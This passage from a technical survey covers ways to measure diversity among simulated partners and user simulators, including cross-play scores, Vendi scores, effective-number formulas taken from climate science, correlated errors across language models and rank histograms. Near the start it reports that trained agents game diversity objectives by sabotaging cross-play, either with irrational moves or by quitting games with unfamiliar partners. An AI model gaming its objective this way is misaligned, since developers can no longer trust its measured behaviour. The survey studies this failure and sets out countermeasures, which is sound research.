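Comparing partners by their game scores can filter out trivial differences. If two partners do well with their own teammates but badly with each other's, they must differ in something that affects the result. LIPO and similar methods therefore penalize high scores in cross-play.

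A partner can also do badly with strangers on purpose. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) demonstrates this in a small game where one player chooses A or B and the other chooses C, D, E or F. In a sensible population of two pairs, one pair plays A and C and the other plays B and F. The standard method instead finds one pair that plays A and D and another that plays B and E. Each pair gives up a little of its own score, ending at 0.9, because this lowers the score between the pairs to −1. No reasonable player would choose D or E, but choosing them raises the diversity score.

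*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a cruder way for agents to sabotage cross-play. In its simple environment, leaving the boundary ends the game, so an agent that recognizes an unfamiliar partner can leave on purpose. This gives it a very low cross-play score even though it hasn't learned a distinct way of cooperating. The paper reports training eight agents with each of several methods and measures sabotage as the fraction of cross-play games that ended early.

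Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, tries to prevent sabotage by making it hard for an agent to tell whether its current partner is familiar. It still picks D and E in the small game, where sabotage doesn't require recognizing the partner. The Rational Policy Gradient paper proposes that every partner must be a best response to some possible teammate. Wang, Rahman and colleagues point out that such a partner could still sabotage in situations that this teammate never reaches. ROTATE's own rule against partners who become impossible to work with applies in every situation the learning agent encounters. Neither rule requires the partner to resemble a person.

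### Scores from a similarity matrix

Another approach is to compare every pair of members and put the similarities in a matrix, $K$. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose test partners whose best responses are diverse. It counts the events in the best response to each partner, as ZSC-Eval does. To get the similarity of two partners, it multiplies their counts for each event and adds up the products. The diversity of a set of partners is the determinant of its matrix.

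If two members each have similarity 1 with themselves and $s$ with each other, the determinant of their similarity matrix is $1 - s^2$. It is largest when they have nothing in common and zero when they are identical. In a set of any size, one duplicate makes the determinant zero. If similarity is computed from raw event counts, the determinant also depends on how active the members are. For example, if the best responses to two partners did everything twice as often, the determinant would be 16 times as large, even though the mix of events hadn't changed. Rescaling the counts first would avoid this.

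The Vendi score is gentler with duplicates. It divides the matrix by $n$, takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 if every member has similarity 1 with itself, and computes

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is $n$ if no two members are at all alike, and 1 if they are all identical. For two members with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75.

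The Vendi score depends on how similarity is measured. For example, ten simulated customers might each open with a different greeting and then make the same request in the same way. Their score is 10 if the similarity measure compares greetings and finds no overlap, but 1 if it compares what the assistant should do for them.

### Descriptions of strategies

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) look for diversity among written descriptions of players, because people naturally describe play in terms of strategy. For example, two chefs may move differently but share the strategy of only carrying onions. A language model writes many short descriptions of how a player might behave, then selects the best ones. A second stage turns each description into a program that plays the game, and revises the program based on how it plays.

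Diversity is the average distance between the descriptions after an embedding model has turned each one into a list of numbers, $e_k$, of length 1:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2(1 - e_k^\top e_\ell)}$$

Nonsensical descriptions can also score well on diversity, so another model grades each description for realism, relevance and specificity, out of 15 in total. Descriptions written independently averaged 14.45 for quality and 0.446 for diversity. PopGen's were more varied but somewhat lower in quality, averaging 12.74 for quality and 0.728 for diversity.

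In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of distinct behaviors from one to eight. With one or two, the trained agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, its worst result was much better. The diversity score leveled off at about four behaviors, and they concluded that the first few already cover most of the game. The score is weak evidence for this because it is an average distance, which can level off even when each new behavior is as different from the others as the first ones were. Better evidence is that average scores with test partners also stopped improving much after four.

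Diverse descriptions also don't guarantee equally diverse behavior. A model that checked recordings of play classified the Overcooked programs as following their descriptions in 63% of cases. Teiletche and colleagues also acknowledge that all their test partners were synthetic. They specified these partners in advance without a language model, which prevented PopGen from copying them, but a study with people is still needed.

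### How far training partners are from test partners

A developer can also measure the distance from the training population to partners outside it. Wang, Chuang and colleagues did this for CooT, an agent that picks its actions using a record of recent games with the same partner. They trained it on games with 36 partners, some of which had hidden preferences, such as liking to stand still or disliking picking up dishes.

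Wang, Chuang and colleagues drew 10,000 random situations in one kitchen, Coordination Ring, and compared what different partners would do. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the test partners was 0.331 for the training partners and 0.298 for a random policy. The team concludes that the test partners were new, since the training partners resembled them less than random behavior did.

A random policy is never very far from any other policy, so this result is not evidence that random partners would have been better. With six actions and natural logarithms, its divergence from a partner who always takes the same action in a given situation is 0.45. Two such partners are 0.69 apart when they choose different actions, so they are further from each other than from a random policy if they disagree in more than about two thirds of situations. The test partners were also simulated, so neither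 number shows how far the population was from people.

CooT nevertheless did well when 36 people played in that kitchen, averaging 63.5 points compared with 53.0 for an agent trained by Zhao and colleagues' entropy method. Half the players chose CooT as the best partner. It played eight rounds in a row with each person, and an agent that can adjust over several games may depend less on its training population than one that has to play well in the first game.

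### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

All these scores assume that agents fail with people because people are unfamiliar partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main problem in Overcooked is unfamiliar situations.

Gessler and colleagues start with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly every time without any agreement between them. But when the researchers trained ten pairs separately and then mixed them, the agents often failed, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random succeeded with everyone. Random presses were ideal training in this game because Bob lacked only experience of the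 other bulbs.

The team then tried a similar method in Overcooked. They let separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth situation, and used these situations as starting points for further self-play. Each agent still trained only with itself. The gap below is the self-play score minus the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, added situations | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, added situations |
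|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

The other two kitchens had hardly any gap from the start. Gessler and colleagues attribute the failures largely to unfamiliar situations. That explanation fits the results in Forced Coordination very well, but it fits Coordination Ring less well because more than half of the gap there remained. The two explanations also overlap, because the added situations came from games between different partners. The test partners were other agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty of playing with people has the same cause.

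Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, where agents see only part of the kitchen and may not know which recipe to cook. Training on added situations helped much less there. In one layout, agents trained that way scored 156 in self-play and −17 in cross-play, and agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored only 46 in cross-play. The team concluded that new methods were needed for these kitchens.

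In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules and tools for writing and testing code, and asked for programs that would work with strangers. The programs could practice only with copies of themselves, not with a population of partners, yet they achieved the best cross-play scores on all six OvercookedV2 layouts tested. On one layout, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 138 in self-play and 137 in cross-play. So practicing with a diverse population isn't the only way to achieve compatibility. But the cross-play partners were programs that the same model had written in separate runs, and Chirra and colleagues describe success with them as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers. They also warn that a diverse set of unseen test partners needn't resemble the partners an agent will meet in the real world.

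Varying the training environment can also make unusual situations familiar to agents. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents in self-play across many computer-generated environments. They report that these agents cooperated successfully with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. This result challenged the common view that self-play can't produce good partners.

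*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that varied environments weren't enough on their own. In a simple foraging game, two agents had to meet at the same one of two goals. Agents from Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, these agents earned about half as much as agents from Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). CECP trains an agent across many environments with a population of partners who also learned across many environments.

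The team then had 73 people each play one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher with people than all the others, including Jha and colleagues' agents, although it had never trained in those kitchens and the agents from older population methods had. Players also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence within each method's partner population, averaged over situations:

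| Partner population | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Average of five kitchens | Most similar pair in any kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.245 | 0.334 | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.384 | 0.377 | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.409 | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 | 0.493 | 0.429 | 0.079 |

The maximum entropy population has a respectable average divergence, but the average doesn't show that two of its partners are nearly identical in one kitchen. CECP's population has the lowest divergence in both kitchens where people played. A developer who chose among these four populations by average divergence would have picked CoMeDi, but people scored higher with CECP. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of divergence, because CECP also trained in many more environments and learned to predict what would happen next in the game, and removing that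 prediction task lowered its cross-play scores.

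## How many distinct partners a population contains

A developer who tests an assistant with a thousand simulated customers gets less evidence than a thousand independent customers would provide if many of the simulated ones make the same mistakes. Members of a population are redundant when they add little because they behave or err like others. The effective number of a population is how many fully independent members would carry the same information as the actual ones. Climate scientists have estimated this number for their models for well over a decade, although they still disagree about what makes two models independent.

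### What makes two models independent

Independent models can still agree. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that good climate models should agree wherever observations already show how the climate behaves. Their independence depends on whether they share errors. The same is true of simulated customers. Two simulators playing Daiki Johnson who both give the correct ZIP code are only following their instructions, but if both volunteer that they can't remember the order number, which the real participant didn't do, they may share a fault.

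Climate scientists look for dependence between models in their ancestry, outputs or errors. Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the code of 167 models and found 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) describes two very close relatives: FIO-ESM takes its atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code from CCSM4 and adds ocean waves. But modeling groups don't always publish their code, and shared code doesn't always lead to shared errors. Many models rightly use the same standard equations of fluid flow, for example.

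Models can be compared by their outputs without access to their code. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similar their temperature or precipitation patterns were. Models from the same institution, models with the same atmosphere component, and successive versions of one model largely grouped together. But two models may also have similar outputs because both are accurate, and discounting them would then penalize accuracy. Different mechanisms can also produce similar outputs.

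Correlating errors avoids the problem with accurate models. Scientists subtract the observations from each model's output and check whether the models are wrong in the same places and in the same direction. Bishop and Abramowitz (2013) did this after removing each model's average bias. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object that removing the bias excludes one of the main things models have in common.

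Annan and Hargreaves argue for starting from the definition in probability theory. Two events $A$ and $B$ are independent, given some background information $S$, if learning $B$ doesn't change the prediction of $A$:

$$P(A \mid B, S) = P(A \mid S)$$

The choice of $S$ matters a great deal. If $S$ is the true climate, independence means that each model's error is independent of the others', so averaging enough models would give an arbitrarily precise answer. Just 19 models would give a climate sensitivity of 3.2 ± 0.3°C. But the models share biases, so they are not independent in this sense.

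Annan and Hargreaves instead let $S$ be the mean and spread of the whole ensemble. Suppose a researcher who knows $S$ predicts the output of the model CSIRO3.0, then sees the output of its relative, CSIRO3.5. If the researcher would then change the prediction, the two models are not independent. Annan and Hargreaves tested nine pairs of models, each pair from a single institution. Moving the prediction 40% of the way from the ensemble mean toward the relative's output reduced the error by about 10%.

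This definition counts two models as independent if they are alike by coincidence or if the researcher doesn't know they are related. The second case is a serious weakness for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. On questions that both models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so anyone relying on published ancestry would have counted them separately, even though they were, for practical purposes, one model. A developer with human data should therefore look at errors, and use ancestry mainly before such data exist.

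### Two effective numbers

Suppose that $n$ members have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of every two members have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With $m$ independent members it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives an effective number for averages:

$$n_{\text{average}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

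For 24 members with a correlation of 0.3, this is 24/7.9, or about 3.0.

Another formula starts from the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of members. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much of the variation lies along each of $n$ separate directions:

$$n_{\text{directions}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

With 24 members and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, one eigenvalue is 7.9 and the other 23 are 0.7 each. The large eigenvalue corresponds to the error that all the members share. The formula gives 24² / (7.9² + 23 × 0.7²), or about 7.8.

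The results differ because averaging cancels most of the variation along the 23 smaller directions and leaves the shared error. A developer who wants an average success rate therefore has the equivalent of 3.0 independent members. But the smaller directions are still real differences between members, and the eigenvalue formula partly counts them. Adding members doesn't help much in either case, because with this correlation the number for averages can never exceed 3.3 and the number of directions can never exceed 11.1. The Vendi score from the previous section gives 15.4 for the same matrix, so an effective number means little unless its formula is reported with it.

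Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, applied the eigenvalue formula to 24 models from the third phase of CMIP. They compared each model with observations from 1979 to 1999 on 35 quantities, such as precipitation and surface temperature, and mapped its errors. Because the maps closely resembled one another, they removed the part of each map that matched the average error map. The formula then gave about 7.5 effective models, and a second method gave about 9. Without this step, the formula gave only three to four. They estimated that a 25th model would have added 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% if all the models had been independent.

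The 7.5 is close to the 7.8 in the worked example only by coincidence. After Pennell and Reichler removed the common part, the average correlation between models was near zero, so all 24 would have counted as independent under the formula for averages. The eigenvalue formula still showed redundancy because it squares the correlations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel.

Annan and Hargreaves doubt that the ensemble contained close to eight independent models. If eight models were independent estimates of the truth, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all eight missed on the same side would be 1 in 128. Scientists could then be 99% sure that the true climate sensitivity lay within the models' range of 2.1 to 4.4°C. Annan and Hargreaves consider that level of confidence unrealistic. They are right to object to this use of the number, because Pennell and Reichler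 reached roughly eight only after removing the error the models shared, and a shared error could put every model on the same side of the truth.

### A thousand personas, one ancestor

A thousand personas run on one language model all derive from that model, so their errors can be correlated. Suppose the correlation between any two personas' errors is 0.3 (an invented figure). The effective number of personas for averages is then 3.3, hardly more than the 3.0 for 24 personas. The number of directions for the thousand personas is 11.0. Suppose also that each persona's error in estimating an assistant's success rate has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of the thousand estimates would have a standard error of 0.3 points if the errors were independent, but 5.5 points with a correlation of 0.3.

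A persona's error is the difference between what it does and what people who fit its description do. Personas are supposed to differ from one another, so a developer can't find these errors by correlating the personas' behavior alone and needs data from the matching people. These calculations apply the climate formulas to personas by analogy. The published measurements mostly compare different language models, which share less ancestry than personas run on a single model.

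### Twenty-four user simulators

The most direct evidence on user simulators comes from Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They tested 24 simulators, including three sizes of GPT-5.4, three Gemini models, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and Gemma models. Researchers had trained two others, UserLM-8b and humanlm-opinion, to imitate people.

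The team took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with AI assistants. A language model summarized what each user wanted. Every simulator then received the same summaries and pursued those goals in conversation with a Qwen assistant.

Another language model described the user's behavior in each conversation, real or simulated, under six headings:

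- what the user asked for and how,
- how the user responded to the assistant,
- what background information the user gave, and when,
- the user's style, such as tone and length,
- the function of each message under a detailed scheme for analyzing dialogue,
- simpler labels for each message, such as "inform" or "request".

An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped conversations with similar user behavior into 500 clusters. The researchers could then compare how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster. As a check, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

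Two samples of real people won't match perfectly, so Mehri and colleagues also measured how much real users diverge from each other, as a floor for comparison. They matched each conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users for some of the simulators.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users (the floor) | 0.028 | 0.020 |
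| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The best simulator for coding was almost nine times as far from real users as other real users were. UserLM-8b had the best result for writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Larger models were not consistently better. When the team compared the raw text of the conversations instead of descriptions of behavior, every simulator looked close to real users, which the team attributes to overlap in wording and subject matter. Part of the gap may come from the assistant, because the WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulators to Qwen, but this seems unlikely to explain most of it. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce terse, businesslike messages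 and added thanks, greetings and farewells that real users seldom included.

Mehri and colleagues then compared the simulators with one another. The 24 simulators form 276 pairs, and the divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of the 552 comparisons across the two tasks. Pairs from the same model family tended to be the most alike. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had an average divergence of 0.14 from the other simulators, but its divergence from real users was 0.387 for coding and 0.579 for writing. The team drew up new groups for the comparison between simulators, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but this simulator was evidently much closer to other simulators than to people, which suggests that the simulators share errors. UserLM-8b differed most from the other simulators, with an average divergence of 0.41.

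Finally, the team combined simulators in pairs, choosing one of the two at random for each conversation. Each cell in the table below gives the divergence from real users, first for the better of the two simulators alone and then for the pair.

| Pair | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 → 0.226 | 0.466 → 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 → 0.288 | 0.537 → 0.514 |
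| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.246 → 0.251 | 0.411 → 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and UserLM-8b | 0.297 → 0.270 | 0.411 → 0.441 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.248 → 0.291 | 0.479 → 0.491 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 → 0.346 | 0.545 → 0.572 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that combining simulators with complementary behavior brings the result closer to real users, while combining similar ones, such as Gemma and Claude Haiku, doesn't help. The gains were small. Pairing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 closed about 9% of the gap between Gemini and the floor on coding, and less than 2% on writing. The Gemma and Claude Haiku pairing also doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because Claude Haiku was much further from real users than Gemma to begin with, and adding a worse simulator tends to make the result worse. A new simulator helps when it does things that people do and the existing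 ones don't, so being unusual isn't enough. GPT-5.4 mini was the second most distinctive of the 24 simulators, yet adding it to GPT-5.4 increased the divergence on both tasks.

### Shared errors in language models

Research on question answering suggests that the problem extends well beyond user simulators. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, given to 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong answers tempt people as well as models. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they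 came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on questions that 100 people had also answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common human answer. On the main set of questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent models by the formula for averages. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent models with the same accuracy.

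Newer models are no more independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put questions from the same three collections to 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. By the formula for averages, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.2 independent models. The eigenvalue formula, applied to the same errors, gave between 3.5 and 4.4, so the two formulas differ on real data much as they do in the worked example.

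Li and colleagues also tested density matching, which is how well the 32 models' answers, taken together, reproduced the proportions of the 100 human answers. Depending on the task, the models did about as well as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people. On average, then, recruiting five people would match human proportions better than using all 32 models.

Kohli found that choosing models from different companies did little to solve this problem. The most highly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear effect of model family among 15 small models. Their numerical estimates were so correlated that 30 answers from different models were only as informative as 1.65 independent answers. A plausible reason is that companies train most language models on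 much the same text.

Even a lower correlation may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from the probability that two models are both wrong. If they are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, it is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share also depends on how often each model is wrong. Suppose two user simulators each miss 30% of the behaviors that matter. Reducing the correlation of their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving each simulator so that it misses only 20% lowers the share that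 both miss to 9.8%.

A small effective number doesn't rule out good support coverage. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A model that disagrees with the rest may therefore be the most useful member of a population when a developer is looking for rare failures. However, a developer can't infer coverage from correlations between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that pairwise correlations understated how often all the models failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended math and code questions, among others.

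Choosing panel members deliberately does somewhat better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with less accurate but more distinctive ones. This raised the number of directions, converted to an equivalent number of people, by 25 to 56% and made the majority answer slightly more accurate. They chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. The alternative is to keep every member and give redundant ones less weight.

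### If people really are alike

A developer could fairly object to any method that penalizes similar outputs, because real customers are also alike. Most people who return an air purifier want their money back and say so in similar words, so a population full of near-copies may be accurate. In the invented example of four customer types, 60% of people were type A, so a population of 100 that matches human proportions should contain 60 of them.

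Real people may also behave alike, but that doesn't justify simulated partners sharing the same errors. If every simulated type A customer is slightly too patient, testing with 60 of them will overestimate the assistant's success rate by as much as testing with one. A developer can check whether real people are as alike as the simulated ones by applying the same measure to both.

In the available comparisons, people were less alike than models. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The human figures are approximate because Kohli drew answers from the pooled human responses and treated the people as interchangeable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1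 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. By the formula for averages, three such models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

These studies asked models for judgments and forecasts, and none asked them to play a customer. Kohli notes that persona prompts might change the correlations but didn't test any. For user simulators, the best evidence against the objection is still Mehri and colleagues' comparison with a floor of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. If the simulators resembled one another only because people do, their divergence from real users would have been close to that floor, but none of the 24 came near it in either domain.

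## What the spread of a population says about people

Simulated partners may differ because real people differ, or because the developer doesn't know what people do and has tried several guesses. Abramowitz and colleagues make a similar distinction in climate science. The climate is chaotic, so even perfect models would disagree to some extent (aleatory uncertainty). Models also disagree because of gaps in knowledge, which better information could reduce (epistemic uncertainty).

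### Variation and ignorance

Suppose a developer builds a population of customers who leave after one, three, five, seven or nine failed attempts to help them, with a fifth of the customers in each group. A second developer thinks all customers are equally patient but doesn't know how patient, and so builds five populations. Everyone in the first leaves after one failed attempt, everyone in the second after three, and so on up to nine. (These numbers are invented.) Together, the five populations contain the same mix of customers as the first developer's population.

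Now suppose that the assistant fails three times before it solves a problem. The first developer should expect to lose 40% of customers. The second should expect to lose either everyone or no one, with a 40% chance of losing everyone if the five guesses are equally likely. The total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within a population} + \text{variance between population averages}$$

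The total is 8 for both developers, but all of it lies within the population for the first and between populations for the second. The first developer therefore assumes that people vary widely but allows for no uncertainty about how they vary, which is overconfident unless the shares came from good data. The second is very uncertain about how people behave but assumes they all behave the same way.

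Observing 50 real customers would quickly show the second developer which guess was closest, but it wouldn't shrink the first developer's spread if customers really vary that much. Pooling several candidate populations mixes these two kinds of spread, so it's better to test the assistant on each population separately and look at the range of results. Even that range will be too narrow if the candidates share errors, as user simulators tend to.

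### Two readings of an ensemble

Climate scientists have disagreed about how the real climate relates to an ensemble's spread. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, set out two readings. In the "truth-centred" reading, models scatter around the truth, like repeated measurements of a table. Averaging then removes error: if the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ models has an error variance of only $\sigma^2/n$. In the "statistically indistinguishable" reading, the truth is one more draw from the distribution that the models came from. The average of $n$ models then misses the truth with variance

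$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which never falls below $\sigma^2$, however many models there are.

Annan and Hargreaves argued for the second reading in 2010. In a blog post about that work, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, Annan (2010) pointed out that nobody can build models that scatter evenly around an unknown truth. The data also count against the first reading. In *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles*, Yokohata, Annan and colleagues (2011) note that the average of the CMIP third-phase models doesn't converge on the observations as models are added, and that the models' errors are correlated.

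Under the second reading, errors are somewhat correlated even when nothing is wrong, because each error is a model's output minus the same observation. If the models and the observation are independent draws with variance $\sigma^2$, each error has variance $2\sigma^2$ and any two errors have covariance $\sigma^2$, so their correlation is 0.5. By the formula for averages in the previous section, even a faultless ensemble of this kind cannot have an effective number above 2. The same would happen if a developer measured the errors of many simulated customers against one real customer. Correlated errors are better evidence of a shared fault when they are measured against the typical behavior of many people.

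Bishop and Abramowitz developed a version of the second reading in 2013. They imagined a set of "replicate Earths", including ours, that share the same physics and greenhouse gases but have different chaotic fluctuations. They adjusted an ensemble to give its members two properties that replicate Earths would have. The equally weighted average of the others is the best estimate of any one of them, and the variance across them at a given moment matches, in the long run, how much each one varies around that average. The average fluctuates much less than any replicate Earth, so it isn't a climate that a planet could have.

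Replicate Earths are the better analogy for people. A real customer is one draw from a varied crowd, not an approximation of some true, central customer. Suppose half of customers open with 4 words and half with 60. The average is 32 words, which nobody writes, and an assistant that practiced with the average customer would meet neither kind. Similarly, if half of cooks always pass on the left and half on the right, averaging their action probabilities gives a cook who picks either side with equal probability each time. Averaging makes sense when the developer wants a single number, such as an overall success rate, and has several estimates of it whose errors are at least partly independent.

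### Rank histograms

Weather forecasters use a standard test called a rank histogram to check whether the observed weather behaves like one more member of a forecast ensemble. The test carries over by analogy to simulated people.

A developer recruits 200 people and gives each of them a task to complete with the assistant. For each person, the developer draws nine new simulated customers, gives them the same task and counts how many words each of the ten types. The developer then records the person's rank among the ten, from 1 for the fewest words to 10 for the most, breaking ties at random. If the person and the nine simulated customers all come from the same distribution, the person is equally likely to have any rank, so about 20 of the 200 people should have each rank. The developer has to draw new simulated customers for each person because, with the same nine, one odd draw would affect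 all 200 ranks.

Here are four possible results, all invented:

| Shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 22 | 18 | 19 | 23 | 17 | 20 | 21 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| U-shaped | 45 | 21 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 21 | 45 |
| Domed | 5 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 34 | 35 | 29 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Sloped | 42 | 34 | 29 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Chance alone gives each count a standard deviation of about 4, so the first row is as flat as can be expected. In the U-shaped row, 90 people typed either less or more than all nine of their simulated counterparts, compared with an expected 40. The usual interpretation is that the population varies too little. In the domed row, only 10 people fell outside that range, which suggests that the population varies too much. In the sloped row, people mostly have low ranks, so the simulated customers are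 too wordy.

A chi-square test can check whether a histogram is flat, but it doesn't account for the order of the bins, so it has little power to detect a gentle slope. Yokohata and colleagues therefore tested separately for slopes, for peaks or troughs in the middle, and for unusually full or empty end bins. They also treated a global map as only about ten independent observations, because neighboring places have similar climates. Conversations from the same person also tend to be similar, so a developer with 200 conversations from 20 people shouldn't treat them as 200 independent observations.

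When Yokohata and colleagues applied the method to the multi-model ensembles from CMIP's third phase, the histograms were close to flat or slightly domed. Annan had found much the same in 2010 and concluded that the worry about too little spread was "a mirage". That conclusion may be too strong, because both tests used the recent climate, which modelers could already observe when they built their models.

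Ensembles made by varying the settings of a single model did worse. In all four that Yokohata and colleagues tested, the observed values of sea level pressure and clear-sky shortwave radiation lay outside the ensemble's entire range for much of the globe. The researchers suggest this was partly because the ensembles' builders had mainly varied settings related to clouds. Personas that run on one language model could have the same weakness. If their descriptions vary only in age and patience, they may differ a great deal in when they give up but hardly at all in how they type an order number.

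### Biases that look like too little spread

A U-shaped histogram can mean that the population is too narrow, but it can also come from a conditional bias, an error whose direction depends on the situation (*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, 2001).

Suppose 100 of the 200 people returned a product and 100 canceled an order. The simulated customers vary as much as people do, but they are too wordy about returns and too terse about cancellations, by about 1.3 standard deviations in each case. The histogram for returns might be 45, 20, 12, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the one for cancellations would be its mirror image. The two add up to the U-shaped row in the table. A developer who responded by making the customers more varied would be fixing the wrong fault. Plotting a separate histogram for each task would reveal the problem.

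The ratio of spread to error has a similar weakness. For each person, the developer calculates the variance $S^2$ of the $n$ simulated partners, and the squared difference between the partners' average $\bar{x}$ and the person's value $y$. Averaging both over all the people gives

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{n+1}{n}\,\langle S^2\rangle}{\langle(\bar{x}-y)^2\rangle}}$$

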